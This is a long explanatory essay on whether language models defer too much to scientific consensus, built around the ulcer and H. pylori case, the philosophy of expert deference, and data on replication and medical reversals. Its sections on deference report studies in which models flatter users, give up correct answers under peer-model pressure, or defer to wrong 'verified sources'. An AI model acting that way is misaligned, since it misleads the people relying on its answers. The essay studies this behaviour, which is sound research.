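# Do language models defer too much to scientific consensus?

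## What it means for a language model to defer to scientific consensus

A scientific consensus is a position that the large majority of relevant experts accept. People now ask large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many questions about science, and the consensus is usually the answer they need. But an answer can report the consensus accurately and still be wrong about how strong the case for it is.

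In 1983 most specialists would have said that stomach acid causes most peptic ulcers, the open sores that form in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Van Der Weyden, Armstrong and Gregory (2005), in *The 2005 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*, describe a field that followed the dictum "no acid — no ulcer" and studied stress and smoking mainly for their effects on acid and on the stomach lining. The answer now is infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a spiral bacterium, followed by anti-inflammatory painkillers such as aspirin. Watanabe, Sekiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Meta‐Analysis*, pooled studies from around the world and attributed 42.5% of ulcers to infection alone, 18.0% to infection together with painkillers, 11.9% to painkillers alone and 13.0% to neither. (They pooled each category separately, so the figures do not add to 100%.) Infection therefore plays a part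 in roughly 60% of cases, which is a majority, but a smaller one than a confident one-word answer would suggest. Among bleeding ulcers, infection alone accounts for only 29.3%.

### Four things an answer can do

A model answering the ulcer question can report what experts think, how strongly they agree, how good their evidence is, and its own probability that the claim is true. Both people and chatbots tend to confuse these.

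Even reporting expert opinion takes some care. The 2005 Nobel Prize press release lists stress and lifestyle, not acid, as the accepted major causes of ulcers in 1982. Marshall and Warren (1984) called the cause "unknown" in *Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, the paper that made the case for the bacterium. A good answer in 1983 would have had to say that specialists agreed acid does the damage but had no real explanation for why some people get ulcers and others don't.

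Agreement among scientists is also different from the evidence for a theory. Acid-reducing drugs healed ulcers, which supported the acid theory. But the ulcers tended to come back, and specialists attributed this to an underlying predisposition that the drugs did not affect. Marshall and Warren suggested that the predisposition might be a myth and that a lingering infection could explain the relapses. An answer at the time could therefore have included both the broad agreement and the weak spot in the evidence without contradiction.

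The model's own probability should depend on all of this, but a model can describe the quality of the evidence correctly and still give a verdict that doesn't depend on it. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented disputes in which two sources with different track records disagreed. They asked each model which source had the better record and, separately, which account it would support. Then they swapped the records. GPT-6 Sol named the better source every time and switched sides every time the records were swapped. Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices.

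### Consensus, dissent and denialism

The philosopher Dellsén argues in *Disagreement and Consensus in Science* that there is no single cut-off for how much agreement makes a consensus. A 51% to 49% split is only a bare majority, while requiring 100% would exclude cases that everyone counts as consensus, such as the reported 97% agreement that humans are warming the climate. Dellsén reserves "unanimity" for 100% agreement and uses "dissent" for disagreement with a consensus position, so dissent can exist alongside a consensus. When too many experts disagree for there to be a consensus, Dellsén calls the situation "dissensus".

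Two distinctions matter when inferring a claim's probability from a consensus. First, experts can agree on a degree of confidence. If nearly every specialist thinks a claim is about 60% likely, they have a consensus of a kind, but an answer that says "experts agree that it is true" leaves out their uncertainty. Second, scientists can accept a theory as a working assumption, using it to make predictions and design experiments, while privately thinking it is unlikely to be true. Published papers, which are a large part of what a model learns from, will often look much the same whether scientists believe a theory or only work with it.

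Denialism is the deliberate rejection of a consensus, usually for commercial or ideological reasons. The tobacco industry's long effort to manufacture a controversy over smoking is the standard example. Marshall and Warren also rejected the prevailing view, but they based their dissent on biopsies from 100 patients and wrote that a study of their kind could not prove cause and effect. Their case is an example of vindicated dissent, a minority position that the field later accepts. Plenty of dissent is just as honest but turns out to be wrong, and is called failed dissent here.

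### Deference and its look-alikes

Deference means adopting a claim because of who holds it rather than because of one's own reading of the evidence. It is easy to confuse with other behaviors that also make a model give someone else's answer.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user, whatever the evidence. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) counts a model as sycophantic only where its support for a claim follows the user's stance more than any new evidence the user has supplied would justify. A model that changes its answer because the user has pasted in a new trial may be doing what it should, just as a patient who changes their mind after hearing a doctor's diagnosis is not pandering to the doctor.

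Source deference is the tendency to adopt an answer because it is attributed to an expert, an institution or a verified source. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found evidence that it differs from sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. They attributed the same wrong trivia answer either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed expertise. Attributing it to the source overturned 45 to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models, and in most of them the source had more influence than the user. In three of the models, Kumar and Chopra also removed the pattern of internal activity associated with a source's endorsement. Agreement with the wrong source fell by roughly 65 to 80 percentage points, while agreement with the wrong user changed far less. A model trained not to give in to its users could therefore still defer to a wrong search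 result.

Models also conform to one another. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 models that a group of other models unanimously preferred a wrong answer. The models gave up 22.8% of their correct answers on a broad multiple-choice test and 71.0% on a test of factual recall. This pressure comes more from how many models agree than from their authority. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) compared the two kinds of influence directly and found that human experts influenced models more than other models did.

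Deference is hardest to distinguish from having learned the same evidence as the experts. Suppose a model says that *H. pylori* causes most ulcers. Its training text included the clinical trials, but also thousands of textbooks and health pages that state the conclusion. The model's answer may come from the trials or from the repetition. When the consensus is right, evidence and authority support the same answer, so correct answers alone can't show which one the model followed.

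One way to separate the effect of a source's status from the effect of its evidence is to hold the evidence fixed and change only how the source is labeled. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, did this with questions whose answers were in an excerpt given to the model. GPT-4o-mini dropped 10.0% of its correct answers when an anonymous second assistant disagreed without giving a reason, and 16.9% when the prompt introduced the same assistant as a specialist. The specialist offered no more evidence than the anonymous assistant, so the label probably accounts for most of the gap, although the two prompts also contained different amounts of filler text, which Tang and Lin had added to even out their length.

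Another way is to add new evidence and see how far the answer moves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the logic with coin tosses in *Same Answer, Different Future*. Someone who starts with no idea how a coin is weighted and then sees one head in two tosses should put the chance of heads at 50%. So should someone who sees twenty heads in forty. If both then see one more head, the first person's estimate should rise to 60%, and the second's only to about 51%. They had given the same answer based on very different amounts of evidence, and this difference showed only after the next toss.

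Li and colleagues ran tests of this kind on nine models and found that the amount of new evidence needed to shift an answer was rather arbitrary. A list of 64 coin tosses and a one-line summary of them contain the same information about the coin. By this measure, though, the list counted as much as 20 to 53 tosses, depending on the model, and the summary as much as 9 to 151. Coin tosses in a prompt are very different from medical knowledge absorbed in training, so this result is suggestive at most. If it does carry over, a model could match the experts' answer today and still respond quite differently from them to the next medical trial.

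### How a model is made

A developer builds a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text, from journal papers to forum arguments, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it better predicts each next word (or fragment of a word). Nobody marks the text as true or false. In preference training, human raters, or a model used in their place, compare answers, and the developer adjusts the language model towards the preferred ones. One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a separate scoring model on the raters' choices and then trains the language model to produce answers that score well. Another is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a scoring model. Finally, a developer or user can supply written instructions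 alongside the question, which change the answer without changing the model.

Predicting text does not obviously favour true claims over popular ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) observes that models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct one, and suggests this is because scattered errors follow no pattern and are therefore hard to learn. The same reasoning implies that pretraining would not filter out a false theory if it were coherent. The acid theory of ulcers was coherent, with a mechanism and a line of treatments built on it, so a model pretrained on the medical literature of 1983 would probably have absorbed it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) tested whether models pick up what is true or what merely sounds true, using surprising facts such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Performance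 swung back and forth during pretraining, so more text did not reliably improve it.

### Calibration and Bayes' rule

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence in its claims matches how often they are true. If a well-calibrated model states 100 claims with 90% confidence each, about 90 of them should be true. If only 70 are, the model is overconfident, and if 99 are, it is underconfident.

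Calibration is measured over many answers. A model that gave the acid theory of ulcers a 90% probability in 1983 would have been wrong, but it might still have been perfectly calibrated, since one in ten claims given that probability should turn out to be false. One famous reversal therefore doesn't prove overconfidence. Calibration also isn't enough to make answers useful, because a model can achieve it by giving every claim the same probability, equal to the share of claims that are true. Researchers therefore also use scoring rules, which reward distinguishing true claims from false ones.

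Bayes' rule says how far a probability should move when evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, where a probability of 5% becomes odds of 1 to 19:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A doctor might give a bacterial cause of ulcers a 5% chance, then read Marshall and Warren's finding that almost all their ulcer patients carried the bacterium. The doctor might judge this result ten times as likely if bacteria help to cause ulcers as if they do not (the numbers are only for illustration). The odds would then rise from 1 to 19 to 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. This is a large change, but the doctor would still side with the majority. A second, independent result of the same strength would bring the odds to 100 to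 19, or 84%. A colleague who started at one in a thousand would reach only about 9% after the same two results.

In real cases, people mostly argue about the likelihood ratio. It depends on how well the rival explanation predicts the same result. In the ulcer case, the obvious rival was that bacteria move into tissue an ulcer has already damaged. Marshall and Warren checked this by setting aside the 31 patients with ulcers. Bacteria and inflammation still went together in the rest, which made the rival less plausible and the ratio larger. The ratio also depends on whether new evidence is independent of the evidence already counted. A tenth textbook that cites the same trial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a reader who multiplies the odds by ten for each textbook will become certain of a claim that rests on one trial.

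A change of a few percentage points is also larger in odds when it happens near certainty. Going from 50% to 55% takes a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, while going from 95% to 99% takes about 5.2. Botas and colleagues measure sycophancy on a log-odds scale for this reason. On that scale, "almost certainly" and "certainly" are further apart than they sound.

### Two opposite errors

A model can place too much confidence in a current view. In 1983, that would have meant saying that acid causes ulcers and dismissing a bacterial cause as not worth mentioning. A model can also place too little confidence in a current view, as it does today if it stops naming *H. pylori* as a cause because a user insists that ulcers come from stress, or if it presents the weakly supported stress explanation as equal to the well-supported bacterial one, which is called false balance.

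A fair test has to include both overturned theories and settled science. A model could get top marks by doubting everything if the test had only overturned theories, or by reciting the textbook if it had only settled science.

Reducing one error can also increase the other. Hussain and Nielbo measured this for peer pressure by scoring how often models kept a correct answer when a group of peers was wrong and how often they accepted a correction when the group was right. Instructions that improved the first score lowered the second. On the multiple-choice test, the strongest published method raised resistance to wrong peers by 7.9 points but lowered acceptance of right ones by 15.3. Asking the model to reason before answering improved both scores, but only in subjects where it could work out the answer for itself. No one can derive the cause of ulcers from first principles, so to do better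 on such a question than simply following or ignoring the majority, a model needs some way to weigh the evidence other people have gathered.

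## When deferring to experts is rational

Almost everyone who believes that *H. pylori* causes ulcers relies on someone else's word, and few of them could read a biopsy themselves. Deferring like this is usually reasonable because the experts know more. But people who can't evaluate the science still have to decide which scientists to trust, and then what to do with any evidence of their own.

### How a novice can choose between experts

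Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a novice who hears two experts contradict each other can have good grounds for thinking that one has the better reasons, even without being able to assess those reasons directly. He is replying to the argument that the novice can only choose blindly, because knowing which expert is right would require checking their claims, which a novice by definition can't do.

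Goldman lists five sources of evidence a novice can use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, credentials, possible bias and track records. All of them can mislead. A novice who can't follow a technical argument may still notice that one expert answers every objection and the other answers none, but a well-coached speaker can give the same impression. Bias is often easier to spot. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

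Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can get. A novice can check some of the expert's past answers, even without being able to judge them when they were given, because many questions get easier with time. Today only an astronomer can say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see whether it happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true must know something, and the novice can then give some credit to the people this expert trains or recommends.

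Judging experts by their track records works less well for theories than for predictions. In 1983 a gastroenterologist could point to many patients whose ulcers had healed on acid-reducing drugs. That was a good reason to take the drugs, but a much weaker reason to believe the specialist's account of why people get ulcers. Often the novice has no records to consult, as Goldman admits is the case for a juror listening to rival expert witnesses.

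### Whether expert opinion replaces one's own reasons

Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that once a novice has found a good expert, the expert's belief should replace the novice's own reasons on the question rather than be added to them. Philosophers call this preemption. The novice still remembers the old reasons but no longer uses them to decide what to believe.

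Zagzebski's case begins with self-trust. Nobody can check that their senses and memory are reliable without using them, so everyone has to take them partly on trust. Other people have much the same faculties, so consistency requires some trust in other people too, and some of them are better placed to find the truth. In *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's book of the same name, Baril objects to the step from trusting oneself to trusting others. Zagzebski defends self-trust on the ground that it spares a person inner conflict, but that kind of benefit doesn't extend to trusting others. If someone trusted their own judgment because they would get a cupcake for it, that would give them no reason to trust anybody else's. The objection seems right, but preemption can survive it because Zagzebski also argues that even a complete egoist should defer when the expert is more likely to be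 right. That argument only requires comparing how often each of them is right.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the main argument of this kind. Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time and a layperson 70%. The layperson could think through each question alone, give the expert's view some extra weight, and choose the answer with more weight behind it. The layperson then does as well as the expert when they reach the same answer, but relies on the worse judge when they differ. So the layperson can match the expert only by following the expert every time. Zagzebski adds an experiment with coloured lights. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, rats learn to bet on green every time and win 75% of their bets. People tend to bet on green only 75% of the time, so they win about 62.5%.

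In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) answers that none of this supports preemption. Someone could follow the expert every time because the expert's opinion always outweighs everything else, which produces the same record without discarding anything. Following the expert except when the expert is clearly wrong would do better still, provided the layperson can tell. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and replies that the patient can stop regarding that doctor as an authority. But Lackey argues that the patient can only notice that something is wrong by weighing the advice against what they already know, which preemption rules out.

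Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, has what seems to be a better argument for preemption, with two premises:

1. If a layperson adds their own evidence to an expert's verdict, they will end up with a somewhat different view from the expert's.
2. If the expert has already considered that evidence, the layperson's different view will most likely be irrational.

The layperson should therefore leave the evidence out, because adding it would often count it twice. In terms of probability, the expert's opinion "screens off" the layperson's evidence:

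P(claim | expert's opinion and own evidence) = P(claim | expert's opinion)

The first premise is hard to dispute, but Grundmann explains that the second fails if the layperson has evidence that the expert lacks, if the expert is relying on something outside their field, or if the evidence allows more than one reasonable conclusion. Grundmann regards such cases as unusual, but in medicine patients quite often know something that the doctor doesn't. For example, a patient with an ulcer may reveal its cause by mentioning that they take aspirin every day, though telling the doctor that stress causes ulcers would add nothing new.

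On absurd advice, Grundmann points out that true claims can sound absurd too. If a rope fits tightly around the equator and someone lengthens it by 12 metres, it can clear the ground by about 1.9 metres everywhere. A layperson who rejected every absurd-sounding claim would reject this one. Grundmann does let the layperson use reasons from outside the field, such as the discovery that most other experts disagree. This answer works well for a patient who can get a second opinion, but it does little for the person in another of Lackey's cases, who was raised in a closed extremist community where everyone they trust teaches the same falsehoods.

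Lackey and Zagzebski disagree less than they appear to. Lackey holds that an expert's opinion is evidence. If the expert has already made good use of everything the layperson knows, the layperson's own evidence should get no weight, as Zagzebski recommends. It should get more when the layperson knows something the expert hasn't considered.

This arithmetic also leaves out the value of keeping one's own reasons. Lackey notes that someone who has relied entirely on an authority is left with very little if the authority turns out to be unreliable. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) finds preemption especially problematic when the layperson and the expert already agree. For example, a medical student who can explain why antibiotics cure many ulcers gains nothing by replacing that explanation with the fact that her professor agrees.

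### What agreement is worth

Someone who defers to a consensus is relying on many experts at once. The classic case for doing so is a theorem by the eighteenth-century French mathematician Condorcet. Suppose 11 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 70% chance of being right. The chance that at least six of them are right is

Σ (k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.7^k × 0.3^(11−k) ≈ 0.92

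where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of 11. The majority is therefore right about 92% of the time. If each judge were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right about 25% of the time, which is worse than asking one of them.

The 92% figure averages over narrow and large majorities. If both answers start out equally likely, each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, and opposing votes cancel out. A 6–5 majority is therefore no more reliable than a single judge, while an 8–3 majority is right about 98.6% of the time.

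Real experts are not independent. They learn from the same textbooks and often analyse the same data. The effect is easiest to calculate when experts estimate a number and someone averages their estimates. If each estimate has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r, the average of n estimates has a variance of

σ² × (1 + (n−1)r) / n

With m independent experts, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

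m = n / (1 + (n−1)r)

At a correlation of r = 0.3, 100 experts count as about 3.3 independent ones. Adding another 900 barely helps, because the effective number, m, can never exceed 1/r. If the correlation fell to 0.05, the original 100 would count as almost 17. A field with shared habits therefore gains much more from a few people with different methods than from many new recruits.

The formula applies only roughly to yes-or-no verdicts, and even the equivalent of 3.3 independent experts can be reliable. If three independent judges are each right 95% of the time, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. A consensus of correlated experts can therefore be excellent evidence, even though it isn't equivalent to a hundred separate confirmations.

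The correlation that matters is between the experts' errors, since good experts will also agree because they are right. Goldman expresses this as a likelihood ratio. Once one expert has endorsed a claim, a second expert's agreement multiplies the odds by

P(second agrees | first endorses it, and it is true) / P(second agrees | first endorses it, and it is false)

A guru's blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the follower's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true of someone who agrees with the guru 80% of the time in either case. But if a scientist would agree 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false, their agreement triples the odds that it is true. This can be true even if the scientist got the idea from another scientist, as long as they also checked it.

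Coady, in *When experts disagree*, objects that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Followers could add evidence by choosing their guru well. If people tend to leave gurus who make mistakes, a large following is some evidence that a guru is reliable. Goldman's ratio can allow for that, though, because such followers would be more likely to agree when the claim is true.

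It is harder to say what a novice should assume when they know nothing about how the experts formed their views. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that the novice could treat experts as independent until there was evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field often share an influence. Goldman is surely right that this happens in modern science, although scientists also have professional reasons to find fault with one another.

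### When some dissent is reassuring

Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a consensus with a few dissenters is often better evidence for a layperson than unanimity. Experts make mistakes, so a few of those who assess a theory independently will probably reject it even if it is true. Experts who simply follow the majority will tend to end up unanimous whether the theory is true or not. Unanimity is therefore a sign of groupthink, in which case the experts who later joined the majority add no further evidence. In the early twentieth century, for example, several French physicists reported seeing N-rays, a form of radiation that doesn't exist, after the eminent physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered them.

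Dellsén illustrates the argument with 100 experts. A layperson knows that at least 51 of them accept a theory, and puts the chance of groupthink at 1%. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 has a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. On these assumptions, the theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it. Acceptance by all 100 supports it about as strongly as acceptance by 86.

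The result depends heavily on the 90%. Suppose, for illustration, that groupthink would produce exactly 100 supporters 20% of the time and exactly 95 supporters 5% of the time. The table shows how much each outcome would then multiply the odds that the theory is true, first with Dellsén's figures for independent experts and then with more accurate ones.

| Chance that an independent expert judges the theory correctly | 95 of 100 accept it | 100 of 100 accept it |
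|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 370 | about 4 |
| 99% | about 1.2 | about 300 |

With 90% accuracy, the 49 remaining experts would all accept a true theory less than 1% of the time, so unanimity looks suspicious. With 99% accuracy, they would all accept it 61% of the time, and the five dissenters need explaining instead. Dellsén accepts that the argument doesn't cover matters on which experts are hardly ever wrong, such as the bacterial cause of tuberculosis. But experts become less likely to be wrong about a theory as evidence builds up, so laypeople can't tell what the dissent means without knowing how hard the question is, which they are not well placed to know.

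Dissent that an industry pays for is poor evidence that other scientists think for themselves, because the industry can probably find some dissenters even if the others don't. So Dellsén seems too generous in suggesting that the theory of human-caused climate change should become more credible when campaigners manage to find scientists who reject it.

Disagreement about related questions may be a more useful sign. Dellsén notes that climate scientists disagree about the precise mechanisms of warming but agree that humans are causing it. This suggests that they draw on different lines of evidence, and a layperson can notice the disagreement without understanding any of that evidence.

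### What a community needs from its dissenters

A scientist who finds that most equally competent colleagues disagree with them has good reason to become less confident, since doing so makes their own beliefs more accurate. But if every scientist deferred to the majority, the field would settle on whichever view gained a majority first, and its consensus would be weaker evidence for outsiders.

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of dissent in *On Liberty* (1859). An unpopular opinion may be true, or may contain some truth that the popular one lacks. Even if it is entirely false, people who never have to answer it forget why they hold the correct view. This is a reason to hear dissenters out, but it does not make any given dissenter likely to be right.

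Philip Kitcher treated this as a problem of allocating work in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990). Suppose ten laboratories are pursuing the more promising of two approaches and together have a 60% chance of success. If two of them switched, the remaining eight might still have a 55% chance, and the two might have 20%. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works rises to 64%. But a laboratory that cares only about backing the likelier approach won't switch. Kitcher's solution relies on a less noble motive, the desire for credit, which can spread the work more sensibly because a scientist who wants credit for a discovery may do better on the less crowded approach. One objection is that nobody knows the chances in advance, and the desire for credit can also draw everyone to the same fashionable topic.

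Miriam Solomon's *Social Empiricism* (2001) relies less on such estimates. Solomon looks at what each theory has already achieved, and holds that consensus is appropriate only when one theory has all the empirical successes. By that standard, dissent about ulcers was healthy in 1983. The acid theory could explain why acid-reducing drugs worked, but the bacterial theory better explained why the ulcers came back.

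Kevin Zollman used the ulcer case to motivate a computer model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In 1954, a study of more than a thousand patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most researchers lost interest for decades in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. In Zollman's model, scientists repeatedly choose whichever of two methods looks better to them, see how well it works, and share the results with their contacts. Well-connected communities settle on a method faster, but they are more likely to choose the worse one.

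Suppose an old treatment cures 50% of patients, and a new one cures either 60% or 40%. A doctor who is 60% confident that the new treatment is better hears that it cured only 4 patients out of 10. By Bayes' rule, that confidence should fall to 40%, and the doctor should go back to the old treatment. But a treatment that really cures 60% of patients will cure 4 or fewer out of 10 about one time in six. If every doctor hears the result at once, they may all switch back, and then nobody collects the data that would show the mistake. If the news travels slowly, some doctors will keep using the new treatment long enough to find out that it works.

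Slower communication leaves patients on the worse treatment while researchers decide which one is better. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) also found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that the benefit of slower communication appears mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and a small difference between the options. When evidence is plentiful, there is little reason to limit communication between scientists.

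A scientist can pursue an unlikely theory without believing it. They can give it a 10% chance of being true and still spend years on it, because the discovery would be important and few others are working on it.

### One model, many readers

A language model answering a question about ulcers has examined no patients, so in one way it is like a layperson. But it has processed far more of the medical literature than any layperson has read. Goldman allows for a weak kind of expert, who knows the evidence and what leading researchers make of it but may not have the right answer, and a good model fits that description fairly well.

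Lackey argues that an expert must also be able to answer questions about their judgment. In one example, an oncologist tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer purely on a colleague's word, without having seen the test results. The diagnosis is correct, but the oncologist can't answer questions about it. A model can nearly always produce reasons when asked, but its verdict may not depend on them, as in Zhang and colleagues' test with conflicting sources.

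A popular model also affects the community in a way that no single doctor does. If a million people ask one model and get the same answer, the correlation between their errors is close to 1, so by the formula above they count as one person, and their later agreement with each other is no further evidence that the answer is right. Experts can also become less independent. If 100 scientists come to rely on one model and the correlation between their errors rises from 0.1 to 0.3, they become equivalent to about three independent experts instead of about nine. Using models from several companies would help only partly, because developers train them on much of the same text, and preference training may make their answers even more alike.

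A model can give everyone the same probabilities and adapt the rest of the answer to the decision each person faces. In 1983, a patient with an ulcer needed to hear that acid-reducing drugs would probably heal it, while a gastroenterologist looking for a research project needed to hear that nobody had explained why healed ulcers came back. This approach is better than giving some users the minority view for the sake of variety, which might help the scientific community but would give some patients worse advice.

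## How often scientific consensus has been wrong

Estimates of how often experts turn out to be wrong run from almost never to more than half the time, mainly because people count different things. Some count single papers, whose results other scientists may or may not believe. Others count medical practices, which doctors sometimes follow without much agreement that they work. Others count guidelines, which depend on how a committee weighs benefits against harms as well as on the evidence. A field's settled theory is the clearest case of a consensus, but also the hardest to count.

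### Single papers

Most of the alarming figures come from replication projects, in which researchers repeat published studies with new data. The best known, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015), repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had reported statistically significant results, meaning results that would be unlikely if there were no real effect. Only 36% of the replications did, and their effects were on average half as large.

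*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a much larger project, tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. The claims were positive results in fields such as psychology, economics and education. The team drew papers at random but could repeat only the studies for which it found suitable researchers and resources. It got a significant result in the same direction for 55.1% of the claims, or 49.3% of the papers if each paper counts once. The typical effect shrank from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

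These percentages depend on what counts as a successful replication. The team tried 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate came from checking whether the original estimate fell within the replication's margin of error, so a replication that found a real but smaller effect could count as a failure. The highest came from pooling the old data with the new, which uses the original result as part of the evidence that it replicated.

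The share of claims that replicate also differs from the share that are true. Suppose a replication has a 90% chance of detecting a real effect and a 2.5% chance of finding a false one in the expected direction by luck. A success rate of 55% would mean that about 60% of the claims are true. If the chance of detecting a real effect is only 70%, about 78% of them are. The replications would nearly always have detected effects of the original size, but real effects seem to be smaller than that, so some of the failed replications probably missed real effects. Bad luck doesn't explain all the failures, though. For 24 of the 274 claims, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and luck would produce only about seven such results even if every claim were false.

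Some results change even when researchers repeat the original analysis on the original data. The Center for Open Science reports that, in the same research programme, such repeats produced precisely the same result for about half of the claims and at least roughly the same result for about three-quarters.

Laboratory biology may be no better. In *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 56 laboratories repeated published experiments that used three common methods, including a maze test of anxiety in rodents. An independent committee accepted the replications of 47 experiments as valid, and 15% to 45% of these experiments replicated, depending on the criterion. The team has since corrected errors in some of its data, so the exact figures may change. One country and three methods are also a narrow basis for a claim about biology in general.

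None of this gives an error rate for scientific consensus, because specialists don't usually treat one positive result as settled. Suppose a claim has a 60% chance of being true, and a good replication would succeed 90% of the time if the claim is true and 2.5% of the time if it's false, as above. A success multiplies the odds by 36 and raises the probability to about 98%, while a failure lowers it to about 13%. A field that waits for independent replications before accepting a claim should therefore be wrong much less often than the results in its journals, but this calculation doesn't show how often fields wait.

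### Medical practices

A medical reversal occurs when a better study finds that an established medical practice does not work or does harm. In *A decade of reversal* (2013), the physician Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed every original article that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from 2001 to 2010. Of the 2,044 articles, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, and 363 of those tested an established one. Of these 363, 146 (40.2%) found the practice no better than a lesser alternative, 138 (38.0%) reaffirmed it, and the rest were inconclusive.

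Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) reported this as meaning that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. But 40% is the share among practices that somebody had decided to test. Trials are expensive, and ethics committees are generally reluctant to let doctors withhold a standard treatment from half of their patients unless there is real doubt that it works. Nobody runs a trial to find out whether insulin helps people with type 1 diabetes. The effect of this selection is easiest to see in odds:

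odds that a tested practice is useless = odds that any practice is useless × (chance that researchers test a useless practice / chance that they test a useful one)

A rate of 40% among tested practices means two useless practices for every three useful ones. If researchers are twice as likely to test a useless practice as a useful one, the rate for all practices is 25%. If they are five times as likely, it is about 12%. Nobody knows the real ratio. It could be below one, because a useless treatment may escape testing when every doctor is sure of it or when the companies that profit from it would rather not find out. But 40% is probably too high for all practices, because researchers usually run such trials on practices they doubt, and journal editors like surprising results.

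Later counts are lower. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the work to *JAMA* and *The Lancet* from 2003 to 2017 and to later years of the *New England Journal*. They counted only randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and dropped 19 apparent reversals that a systematic review contradicted. (A systematic review collects and assesses all the studies on a question.) In cancer medicine, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers trials in leading oncology journals from 2009 to 2018. The rates look very different depending on the denominator:

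| Review | Reversals | Share of studies of established practices | Share of studies of any medical practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A decade of reversal* | 146 | 40% of 363 | 11% of 1,344 |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 | 24% of 1,644 | 13% of 3,017 |
| *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* | 64 | 13% of 495 | 4% of 1,542 |

The share of studies of any practice that overturned an established one is a poor measure of how often doctors are wrong. Beyond the studies of established practices, it mostly adds studies of new treatments, which couldn't have overturned an established practice. People sometimes quote this share because it sounds more reassuring.

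Many of these reversals did not overturn a consensus either. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that even a few doctors or patients used it outside trials. Their reversals include wearing fitness trackers to lose weight and giving vitamin A to newborns, although the World Health Organization had already said there was too little evidence to recommend the vitamin. Compression stockings after a stroke are a better example of experts being wrong. National guidelines recommended them to prevent blood clots, but in a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots were about as common with the stockings (10.0%) as without them (10.5%). Adverse events occurred in 5% of the patients who wore them and 1% of the others.

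A reversal can also turn out to be mistaken. Herrera-Perez and colleagues list annual mammograms for women in their forties as a reversal, based on a trial of 160,921 women. After about 11 years, the women offered screening had 17% fewer deaths from breast cancer. The margin of error ran from 34% fewer to 4% more, so the result was not statistically significant. The trial counted as negative, although it had not shown that screening was useless. Duffy and colleagues published the trial's final results in 2020, after about 23 years, and found a significant reduction in breast cancer deaths during the first ten years. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals, and for the others the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist. Counting only confirmed reversals would cut the reversal rate among established practices from 24% to about 13%.

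### How long medical conclusions last

Another approach is to start with what doctors once concluded and see how much of it survives. This avoids some of the selection problem, because it doesn't depend on anyone having chosen to challenge a particular claim. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research* (2002), Poynard and colleagues asked experts to judge 474 conclusions about hepatitis and cirrhosis from articles published between 1945 and 1999. The experts considered 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. Poynard and colleagues estimated the half-life of a conclusion at 45 years.

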